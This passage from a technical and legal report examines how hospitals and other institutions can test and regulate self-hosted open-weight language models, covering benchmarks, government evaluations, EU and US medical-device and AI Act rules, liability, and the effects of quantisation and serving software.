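General benchmarks can also help a tester. R1 correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which is a good reason not to let it answer from memory. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, its 70-billion-parameter distilled version 65.2% and the 32-billion one 62.1%. DeepSeek's card has no SimpleQA score for the distilled versions, so the smaller Chinese hospitals that run them lack the most useful figure for judging the risk of invented facts.

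Kimi K2.6's result on APEX-Agents is the closest thing to a test of bank work. The model failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did only slightly better, passing 33.3%. A bank might reasonably conclude that neither model should be given a whole assignment, but the scores are little evidence of how well either would pull figures from a loan file.

Independent reviewers have also found the documentation thin. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* page reports that the developer discloses only the size and languages of the data for the main phase of training, and only the size of the data for the later phases. It also finds no information on biases, risks or limitations in the model card.

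Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares whole companies. According to Stanford University (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and that of the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes part of the fall to stricter criteria for several indicators. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?*. The index team compiled both companies' reports itself and did not score Moonshot AI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

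IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. So a developer can release a model's weights and still document it well. A hospital choosing between two models of similar ability could reasonably prefer the better-documented one, although a high score is not evidence that the model writes good summaries.

### Government evaluations

Governments already test open-weight models and publish the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs benchmarks on new models and compares them with earlier ones. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then seven months old, with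 mixed results on safeguards and security.

CAISI is fast enough to be useful to institutions. Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model's release. The first of the Chinese hospital deployments of R1 that Jiang and colleagues found came three weeks after that model's release, so a shared test published that quickly would have reached nearly all of those hospitals before they installed the model.

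The subjects tested are less helpful. For an earlier Moonshot AI model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. When Kimi K3 came out, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it could attack computer networks. UK AISI uses narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. On one range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

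A hospital's security team should know this, because criminals can download K3 too. The information does not help the hospital decide whether K3 can summarise a patient's history.

Some of the American work also has a political purpose. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The measurements may still be accurate, but a hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model would be better off looking at the individual results than the headline.

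CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations for federal purchasing, according to a NIST list of its work. Such evaluations are closer to what a hospital or bank needs, because a buyer has a particular use in mind. A health ministry or banking supervisor could commission similar tests of the few open-weight models that its institutions run most.

### Certificates for hospitals

American health care has a different kind of shared scheme. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI followed their 2025 guidance with a certification programme and practical playbooks. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that both critical access hospitals and large groups can apply. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

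The programme covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. It "does not evaluate or certify individual AI products", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy Bookman. A certified hospital has therefore shown that its procedure for testing AI is sound, but another hospital running the same model learns nothing about how the model performed.

The playbooks save a small hospital from writing its own policies, but the hospital still has to read the 299 discharge summaries, which takes far more time than the paperwork.

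### Clinical tests that anyone can use

Medical examinations are the easiest clinical tests to share, but Hokkaido's team found that they no longer separate the best models. The DeepSeek studies that Jiang and colleagues collected are closer to medical work, but most were small and used simulated patients. If the research teams had agreed on one method and one set of tasks, hospitals could have combined the results into a much larger test.

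A testing body can keep its questions secret so that they stay out of training data, and open weights make this easier. Ten hospitals could each run the same downloaded model on their own discharge summaries, have doctors count the critical errors and publish only the counts. No patient record or test question would leave the hospitals, whereas testing a closed model would usually require sending the records to its vendor.

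Somebody would still have to pay the doctors. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from a hospital's private installation and has already disclaimed liability for the results. Developers do pay for tests that protect their reputation. For example, Moonshot AI traced many complaints about odd benchmark scores to users running its models with the wrong settings. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the free test kit it released in response.

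The kit lets an institution compare its installation with Moonshot AI's. It first checks the settings, then runs benchmarks for reading text in images, understanding pictures, long calculations and calling tools correctly. The long calculations are meant to expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss. Moonshot AI's own full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, and included a programming test that the company has not released. That is mostly machine time, so a hospital with the hardware could run the kit even if it had no doctors to spare. A pass would mean that the model runs properly, but the hospital would still need evidence that the model writes good summaries.

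### How much local testing remains

One objection is that people can learn little from a general test about how a model will handle one hospital's notes or one bank's customers. Qiu and colleagues found uneven results across groups of patients, which supports this objection.

Shared tests can still rule out bad models. Lausanne's hospital found that one medical model called every patient "John Doe", so no other hospital needed to spend a day discovering the same fault. A serious fault that turns up in several hospitals is likely to turn up in the next one. Good results carry over less reliably, because the next hospital may have the kind of record that the model handles badly.

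How far a good shared result reduces the local work depends on how similar the cases are. Suppose testers have checked *m* discharge summaries from other hospitals without finding a critical error, and a hospital decides to count each as a fraction *w* of a local case. If its own *n* cases are also free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/(*n* + *wm*)</sup>.

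Statisticians call this way of discounting outside data a power prior. Setting *w* = 0 gives the same result as testing alone. The table assumes 1,000 shared cases and a hospital that wants to rule out error rates above 1%.

| Weight of each shared case | Local cases needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1 | 199 | 33 hours |
| 0.2 | 99 | 17 hours |
| 0.3 | 0 | None |

As the last row shows, a hospital that counts each outside case as just under a third of one of its own cases could conclude that it needs no local testing. It would be safer to set a minimum for local testing, such as the ten-hour test with 59 clean cases, whatever the shared results.

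The hospital also needs a basis for choosing the weight, which a single average from the testers doesn't provide. If the testers published error counts by hospital and type of record, a newcomer could see how much the results vary. Similar results at ten hospitals would justify a fairly high weight. If two of the ten had most of the errors, the newcomer would need to find out what those two had in common before relying on the other eight.

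## Whether the law treats the institution as the user or the maker

A hospital that relies partly on outside tests has to decide how much local evidence is enough, unless the law specifies this. What the law requires depends largely on whether the hospital counts as the user or the maker of the AI system. A maker has to show that the system is safe before anyone uses it, while a user mostly has to follow the maker's instructions and supervise the results. A self-hosted model may come with no instructions for the hospital's purpose, and if the hospital is legally only a user, nobody has to produce evidence that the model is safe for that purpose.

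The EU AI Act calls the maker the "provider" and the user the "deployer". Their duties differ most for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests accuracy and robustness, writes technical documentation and instructions, and completes a conformity assessment (a procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements) | Assigns competent, trained people to oversee the system |
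| During use | Monitors performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Follows the instructions, watches for problems, alerts the provider and keeps logs for at least six months |

### Bonn's finding that it is a deployer

University Hospital Bonn's compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer of its self-hosted DeepSeek-R1. The EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, make this doubtful. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, even free of charge. An organisation that builds a system for its own staff can therefore be both provider and deployer.

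DeepSeek is the provider of the R1 model, but the model's weights become a system only when someone adds serving software and a way to enter text. Bonn's team chose and connected these parts, wrote ten prompt templates and defined the intended use. It published the package as "ukb-gpt", after the hospital's German initials. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for the provider of a system that integrates a model, including one from another supplier. This term describes Bonn's role better than "deployer" alone.

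Bonn could reply that it only installed and configured finished open-source components, as any IT department does, and that the Act does not say how much work amounts to developing a system. This would be a good argument for a hospital that installed a ready-made chat program unchanged, but it is weaker for one that wrote a template for drafting the conclusions of radiology reports.

A separate test determines who is the provider of the model. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that a system and its model can have different providers. Quantising R1 took far less computation than the one-third threshold that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses, so Bonn did not become the provider of a new model. A compliance department that applied only this test could easily conclude that the hospital was just a deployer.

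#### How a deployer becomes a provider

Even an organisation that starts as a deployer can take on a provider's duties later. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

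The third is the most likely in a hospital. The law treats a general chat assistant as a different product once the hospital sets it up to suggest diagnoses, even if no one changes the weights.

Once the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, the new provider can ask the original provider for help. Under an amendment adopted in July 2026, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. That is much of what a hospital's testers lack. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty may also not apply to a developer that only published weights, because it may never have provided a system.

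From the same dates, the maker of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each component supplier on the information and technical help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A hospital that built a high-risk system on R1 would therefore seem to need such an agreement with DeepSeek. The MIT License doesn't oblige DeepSeek to provide any help, and DeepSeek is unlikely to negotiate with every hospital that downloads its weights.

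Official guidelines may settle some of this. The EU's AI Office was still preparing them in June, covering how responsibilities divide along the supply chain and what counts as a substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### When the high-risk duties begin

A provider whose system is not high-risk has few duties. Providers and deployers of all AI systems must help their staff understand AI, but since July they have not had to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Bonn's compulsory course therefore goes further than the Act now requires.

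The heavier duties start later than lawmakers first planned, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set these dates:

| System | High-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or helping judges research and interpret facts and law | From 2 December 2027 |
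| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices, if they meet the high-risk conditions | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The rule for existing systems gives institutions a reason not to improve them. A private hospital that installs a high-risk tool in 2027 can keep using it indefinitely without meeting the new duties, but it may have to meet all of them if it replaces the model with a better one in 2029.

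Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the hypothetical bank's credit memos about companies fall outside it, though a memo about a sole trader might not. A court that uses a model to summarise filings for a judge is closer to a listed use, but it might still qualify for an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on the exception has to document its reasons before putting the system into service, so a court that built its own tool would have to do this itself.

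A different test applies to medical systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product under one of the Annex I laws, or a safety component of one, and that product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, having a person check the output does not remove high-risk status, because it does not change the system's purpose. A hospital therefore cannot rule out that status by requiring a radiologist to read every draft, and first has to establish whether its tool is a medical device.

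### When a language model becomes a medical device

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. DeepSeek gave R1 no medical purpose, so the downloaded weights are not a device. A tool that a hospital builds on them may be one, because the hospital decides the tool's purpose.

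Under EU guidance, software can be a medical device only if it does more than store, transmit or search data and serves individual patients. A program that uses a patient's results to suggest a diagnosis qualifies, but one that finds a passage in a hospital manual does not. Software can be a device even if a doctor makes the final decision. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks prescriptions against a patient's data can be a medical device even though it never acts on the body.

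Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. A company selling it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. An AI device that needs this assessment is normally also high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in class I, may avoid the high-risk classification.

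The five approvals that Nowak and colleagues describe at Bonn do not include an assessment under device law. The hospital says the purpose is text support without autonomous clinical decisions, but it may still need an assessment, because many medical devices only inform a doctor.

### The exemption for devices made in-house

Few hospitals could put every internal tool through a notified body. Article 5(5) of the device regulation therefore lets a health institution make devices for its own use without one. The institution must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements, as well as these conditions:

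| Condition | What it means for a self-hosted model |
|---|---|
| The institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity | It cannot give the finished tool to a neighbouring hospital |
| An appropriate quality management system covers manufacture and use | Staff follow written procedures for testing, approving and changing the tool |
| No equivalent device on the market meets the patient group's specific needs at the appropriate level of performance | The hospital compares commercial products and records why they fall short |
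| The institution gives the authority information on request | It can justify making, modifying and using the tool |
| It publishes a declaration | The declaration names the hospital, identifies the tool and confirms that it meets the safety requirements, or explains any exceptions |
| It keeps detailed technical documentation | The file covers the production process, design, intended purpose and performance data |
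| It makes the device as documented | The weights, prompts and software in use match the file |
| It reviews clinical experience and corrects problems | Somebody collects reports of bad drafts and acts on them |

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and national authorities can inspect an institution or restrict particular types of in-house device.

Performance data would fill the main gap in Bonn's approvals, none of which required a particular level of accuracy. The regulation sets no error rate, so the hospital would have to choose and justify one. The public declaration is less useful to outsiders, who would learn that a tool exists and that the hospital considers it safe, but not how many cases the hospital tested.

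The comparison with commercial products is probably the hardest condition for a hospital to meet when it runs its own language model. Hospitals usually choose to host a model for privacy, cost or control over versions, and none of these is obviously a specific need of a patient group. A hospital could argue that the available products handle its language or its type of record badly, but it would need to test them to show this. The argument becomes harder to make as more companies sell approved reporting tools.

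#### Reforms

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would loosen the exemption. It would allow an institution to transfer an in-house device if this served patient safety or public health. A university hospital could then build and test a discharge-summary tool and pass it to small hospitals that could not afford the testing. The proposal would also end the comparison with commercial products for laboratory tests, but its summary includes no such change for other medical devices. The current conditions remain in force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the changes.

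Under the same proposal, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The device industry wanted a similar change in the July amendments, but lawmakers moved machinery out of the main regime and kept medical devices in it. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, called this "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought".

A device that qualifies for the in-house exemption needs no outside assessment, so on a plain reading of the Commission's draft guidelines it is not high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital could therefore be both the provider of an AI system and the maker of a medical device without having any of the Act's high-risk duties. Its main legal reason to collect evidence before use would then be Article 5(5), which sets the conditions for the exemption. If the hospital failed to meet one of those conditions, it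 would lose the exemption and could face both the device procedure and, from August 2028, the high-risk duties.

### American rules on decision support

In the United States, Congress has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exclusion in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software must meet four criteria:

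- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives support or recommendations to health professionals, rather than to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

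Wang and Zhou, in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, describe the FDA as favouring supportive suggestions over a single, specific output. Since the January revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device requirements against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is hard to meet with an open-weight language model. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in validation, but a hospital cannot describe training data that the developer has not disclosed. The hospital can still show the doctor the passages the model used and the results of its own tests, so local validation helps keep the software outside device regulation.

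The law is unclear on software that a hospital makes for itself. The FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they create software solely for their own professional practice and do not promote it to others. This exclusion can extend to colleagues in a group practice, but it is much less clear whether it covers an IT department serving thousands of employees. The decision support criteria are therefore a safer basis for a hospital's plans.

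#### The duty not to discriminate

Another American rule applies to a hospital whether or not it made the software. Under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health providers that receive federal funds must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything they use to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a language model. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

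A risk calculator has a short list of inputs, but a language model reads whole notes, which almost always mention age and sex. A hospital would be wise to treat any language model that supports clinical decisions as covered by the rule. The rule does not prescribe a test, but it is hard to reduce a risk without measuring it. Comparing critical errors between groups of patients would be reasonable evidence that the hospital tried to reduce the risk.

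### England's paired safety standards

The National Health Service in England has one clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy it, DCB0160. Each requires a suitably trained and registered clinician to serve as clinical safety officer. Each also requires three main records: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case setting out the evidence and argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

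The manufacturer of a commercial product gives the hospital a safety case, and the hospital adds to it the hazards that arise from its own wards and working practices. A hospital that assembles a system around downloaded weights has no manufacturer's safety case to start from. DCB0129 counts assembling or adapting a system as manufacture, so the hospital has to meet both the standard for manufacturers and the standard for organisations that deploy systems.

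A hospital's hazard log might include the risk that the model leaves a suspicious nodule out of a summary. The hospital would record possible causes, such as a report too long for the model to process in full, and rate the severity and likelihood of harm. It would then list controls, such as a warning when software cuts off the text, and evidence that they work. The standards set no maximum error rate, but they require a named clinician to take responsibility for the judgment.

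The English approach makes it less important whether an institution counts as the user or the maker, because both roles require safety work. The approach is weaker when an institution hosts its own model, because the same small team may write both safety cases. If the team misses a hazard as manufacturer, it will probably miss it again as user.

### One model, two tasks

Suppose a hospital runs R1 on its own server and offers radiologists two functions that use the same weights. One translates a finished report into language a patient can understand. The other drafts the report's conclusion from the findings and the referring doctor's question. Bonn's template for the second task includes an instruction to give the referring doctor a "clear basis for decision-making" about further management.

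| Rules | Translating the report | Drafting the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Probably not a device, since the aim is to preserve the medical content | Probably a device, since it produces information for diagnosis and treatment |
| EU AI Act | Hospital probably a provider, but of a system that is not high-risk | Hospital probably a provider; high-risk from August 2028 unless the in-house exemption applies |
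| FDA guidance | Probably not a device, since it recommends nothing | Possibly outside device regulation, if the model reads only text and the radiologist can check the basis |
| US anti-discrimination rules | A qualified human translator must review the text | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination |
| English safety standards | Both standards apply | Both apply, with more serious hazards to control |

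In the EU, the hospital's legal duties depend more on what it intends the model to do than on the harm the model could cause. A translation that turns "no sign of a tumour" into "sign of a tumour" could be as damaging as a wrong conclusion, yet the hospital would probably not have to provide evidence under either device law or the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the hospital asked the model to explain the findings and advise the patient what to do next, the model would be doing more than translating, and those rules might then apply.

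American rules are stricter about translating a radiology report than about drafting its conclusion, although translation looks like the easier task. The section 1557 regulation requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if accuracy is essential or the original contains complex or technical language. A radiology report for a patient with limited English easily meets that description. The radiologist who wrote it can do the review only if they are also qualified to translate into the patient's language. The FDA's position on the drafted conclusion depends heavily on the input. If the hospital gave the software the scan itself instead of the typed findings, the software would fail the first criterion.

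In England, drafting the conclusion probably also raises the question of device regulation, because a conclusion that interprets findings goes further than a summary. In 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations, NHS England advised that even summarising with generative AI was likely to make a product a medical device, unlike plain transcription.

A hospital can handle the difference by treating each template as a separate product with its own intended use, approval and test file. It could release the translation function after a short review and hold back the other until the device file is complete. A free-text chat window undermines this separation, and a written ban on using it for conclusions will not be convincing if managers knowingly tolerate that use.

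### Liability when a patient is harmed

A hospital that has satisfied its regulator may still have to pay an injured patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

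The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds a drafting tool around R1 could fit it. The hospital might object that it provides a public service, while the directive covers only use in the course of a commercial activity. The Court of Justice rejected a similar defence under the old directive in 2001, in a case about a Danish public hospital where a fluid made in-house to flush a donated kidney had ruined the organ. The Court held that public funding did not exempt the hospital's owner. The ruling concerned a physical product and may not apply to software, but it is a bad precedent for hospitals.

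#### Free software and modifications

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This clearly protects a volunteer, but DeepSeek sells access to its models, so a court might treat the free release as part of its business. If the exemption applies, the patient cannot claim from the developer under the directive, but a manufacturer that builds the model into its own product remains liable for faults that come from the model. If the exemption does not apply, the licence's disclaimer will not defeat the patient's claim, because a manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The patient would still have to pursue a company in China, whereas the hospital is nearby and probably insured.

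Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. Where safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Quantising a model can change its performance, and a template for radiology conclusions gives it a new purpose. A hospital could therefore count as a manufacturer when a patient sues, even if its changes fall far below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a model provider.

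Bonn's service began before the new directive applies, so the 1985 directive covers the original installation. If the hospital replaces R1 with a different model in 2027, a court could well treat the result as a new product under the new directive.

Records are likely to matter a great deal in such cases. A court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the hospital refuses or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Good test results would help the hospital's defence. But Bonn's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, while a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By then, the hospital might no longer be able to show what the model wrote and what the radiologist changed. It could reduce this problem by keeping the model's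 draft with the signed report in the patient's record, if its privacy rules allow.

#### Hospitals in China

Wang and Zhou count more than 830 Chinese hospitals that had installed DeepSeek locally by June 2025. If the model contributes to a misdiagnosis, they expect hospitals and doctors to face claims for faulty treatment rather than for a defective product. For a treatment claim in China, the patient must show that the hospital or its staff were at fault. Product liability does not depend on fault, and the patient can claim from the producer, the seller or the hospital that used the product.

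Chinese regulators treat AI software as a device if it processes data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that works only on other information, such as patients' complaints or the conclusions of examination reports, is not a device. Translating a radiology report is therefore unlikely to make a model a device. The status of a model that drafts the report's conclusion is less certain, because the findings it works from are text but describe a scan. Wang and Zhou argue that a product containing DeepSeek should count as a device if it processes medical data and doctors mainly rely on its recommendations. At present, they say, DeepSeek mostly provides information and doctors make the decisions.

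The courts would then ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. A doctor may follow or reject the model's suggestion, but has to exercise judgment either way. Wang and Zhou illustrate this with a lawsuit that Chinese websites invented, in which 80% of a hospital's initial cases relied on AI reports and doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing each one. They think such quick reviews could amount to a failure of care. They found no real court ruling on harm from medical AI in China's public case database, so their conclusions are still a prediction of how courts would rule.

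Hospital managers can also be at fault under this analysis if they introduce a system without sufficiently evaluating and validating it, or fail to train staff or maintain the system. An expert consensus from March 2025 recommends that hospitals assess clinical needs, data quality and infrastructure, and legal and ethical risks before installing DeepSeek. A patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does, though it is not law. A Chinese hospital can therefore be liable for skipping validation even if the courts never call it the maker, but only after a patient is harmed and proves the hospital was at fault.

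## Whether published test results hold for the local installation

A hospital can do less of its own testing if a model's published test results also hold for the copy on its server. The weights are the same, but the rest of the local installation rarely matches the one tested. Experiments so far suggest that average scores on general tests carry over well for large models stored with at least four bits per weight. Results carry over less reliably for small or heavily compressed models, for tasks that involve calling tools, and for individual cases.

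A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token that could come next, the serving software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. If an early pick changes, the model continues from different words and may reach a different conclusion. A pick can change because of a difference in the stored weights, the text that reaches the model, the rule for picking tokens or the arithmetic.

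### Quantisation

A four-bit number can take only 16 values. To store weights at this precision, software typically divides them into blocks, keeps a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. The rounding errors affect every later calculation. Bonn had to quantise DeepSeek-R1 because the weights are slightly too large for its server even at eight bits. Nowak and colleagues used activation-aware weight quantisation, which runs sample text through the model to find the most influential weights and protects them from rounding errors. Hokkaido did not have to quantise Kimi K2.6 itself because Moonshot AI already distributes the model at four bits.

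*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared compressed versions of R1 with DeepSeek's own service on nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The weighted average fell from 85.8 to 85.2 at four bits and to 84.3 at three. A standard two-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size, fell from 75.5 to 68.7. The four-bit result is encouraging for Bonn, but Zhao and colleagues used a different compression method and did not test radiology reports. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that distilled versions of R1, the kind that smaller Chinese hospitals run, lost almost nothing with four-bit weights, but that three-bit weights were risky.

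Two studies used MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions with four options each. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers the first three models in the table, and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) covers the other four.

| Model | Parameters | Correct at full precision | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
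|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 71.0% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 65 billion | 44.1% | 44.5% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 64.8% | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Med42 | 8 billion | 61.0% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 59.6% | 59.6% | 58.9% |
| BioMistral | 7 billion | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Eight-bit compression made almost no difference. At four bits, Med42, a model with extra medical training, had the biggest loss, 4.1 percentage points. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a specialised model tolerates compression better than a general one.

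Results are less clear for open-ended answers. On 150 simulated conversations about health, the four-bit version of Llama 3.1 lost 23% of its score. The smaller Qwen2.5 lost only 3% overall but 27% on the 19 emergency cases. This is weak evidence, because 19 cases are very few and each model graded its own answers. Still, Twagirayezu and Mitra overstate the safety of eight-bit compression when they call it safe for every model and test, since Qwen's emergency score fell by 9% at eight bits. Their most striking result on multiple-choice questions, a 20% loss for BioMistral on a second test, also means little, because the model's score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% and both are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

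Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026) compressed four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters more severely, reducing both the weights and the intermediate values to four bits. Average accuracy on three medical tests stayed at 37%, but the compressed models chose the same option as the originals only 68% of the time. On one test, accuracy rose from 32% to 37%, although the compressed models chose the same option as the originals only 49% of the time.

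The compressed models' explanations were also less useful. On that test, the original models could work out their own answer from their explanation 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the compressed ones. A doctor who checks an answer by reading the explanation would therefore have less information to judge it by. These were weak models, and a stronger model is probably less likely to change its answer because of small errors. But the experiment gives testers a good reason to compare answers case by case.

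A tester can detect quantisation by comparing the installation with a trusted copy. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the installation's output to a reference copy and check at each step whether the reference copy would have picked the same token with the same random seed. Over 98% of tokens match when the two configurations are equivalent, and 300 tokens are enough to identify four-bit quantisation almost perfectly. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes a similar check, using a fingerprint based on 1,024 fixed prompts.

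A hospital whose server is too small for the uncompressed model could run that model on a rented machine as the reference, using public text so that no patient data leaves the building. The comparison can show that the two installations differ, but someone still has to find out whether the difference matters for patients.

### Serving software and the chat template

Models are trained on conversations in a particular format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A small piece of code called the chat template puts conversations into this format. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested two downloadable copies of a programming model whose files lacked a template. The serving software substituted a generic one, and the copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks. With the correct template, the same copies solved 98 and 101.

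Moonshot AI measured how much the performance of its Kimi models depends on who runs them. In November 2025 it sent 4,000 requests to each of about 15 installations of the same weights, including two that used the free serving programs vLLM and SGLang. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports trigger similarity, which is the F1 score for calling a tool in the same cases as the official service, and the share of calls in the correct format. The table shows some of the results for one version of Kimi K2.

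| Installation | Trigger similarity | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's official service | Average of 84% when repeated | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The rows for vLLM and SGLang matter most for self-hosting, because Bonn uses vLLM and Hokkaido uses SGLang. With each program, about a quarter of the tool calls were unusable, even though the weights were the same as in the official service. A newer Kimi model tested on the same day formatted 87% of its calls correctly with vLLM and 96% with SGLang. Both programs have changed since, so these figures are a general warning about installations and don't measure the current software.

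vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by an engineer who investigated the problem, describes three faults in the software. vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker opening the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. It also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. And it rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form. Only 218 tool calls worked before the fixes and about 1,000 after, compared with 1,286 on the official service.

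Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents these calls with extra software that limits which tokens the model can produce. A published score for a developer's own service can therefore depend on software that does not come with the weights.

The engineer found the main fault by building the full prompt by hand and sending it to the model through a simpler interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM prepared the text. A hospital can do a similar check by logging the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the developer's example. A slightly wrong template may only make good answers less frequent, which is harder to notice than outright nonsense.

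### Sampling settings, context limits and draft models

The serving software does not always pick the token with the highest score. If token *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of picking it is proportional to

exp(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *T*),

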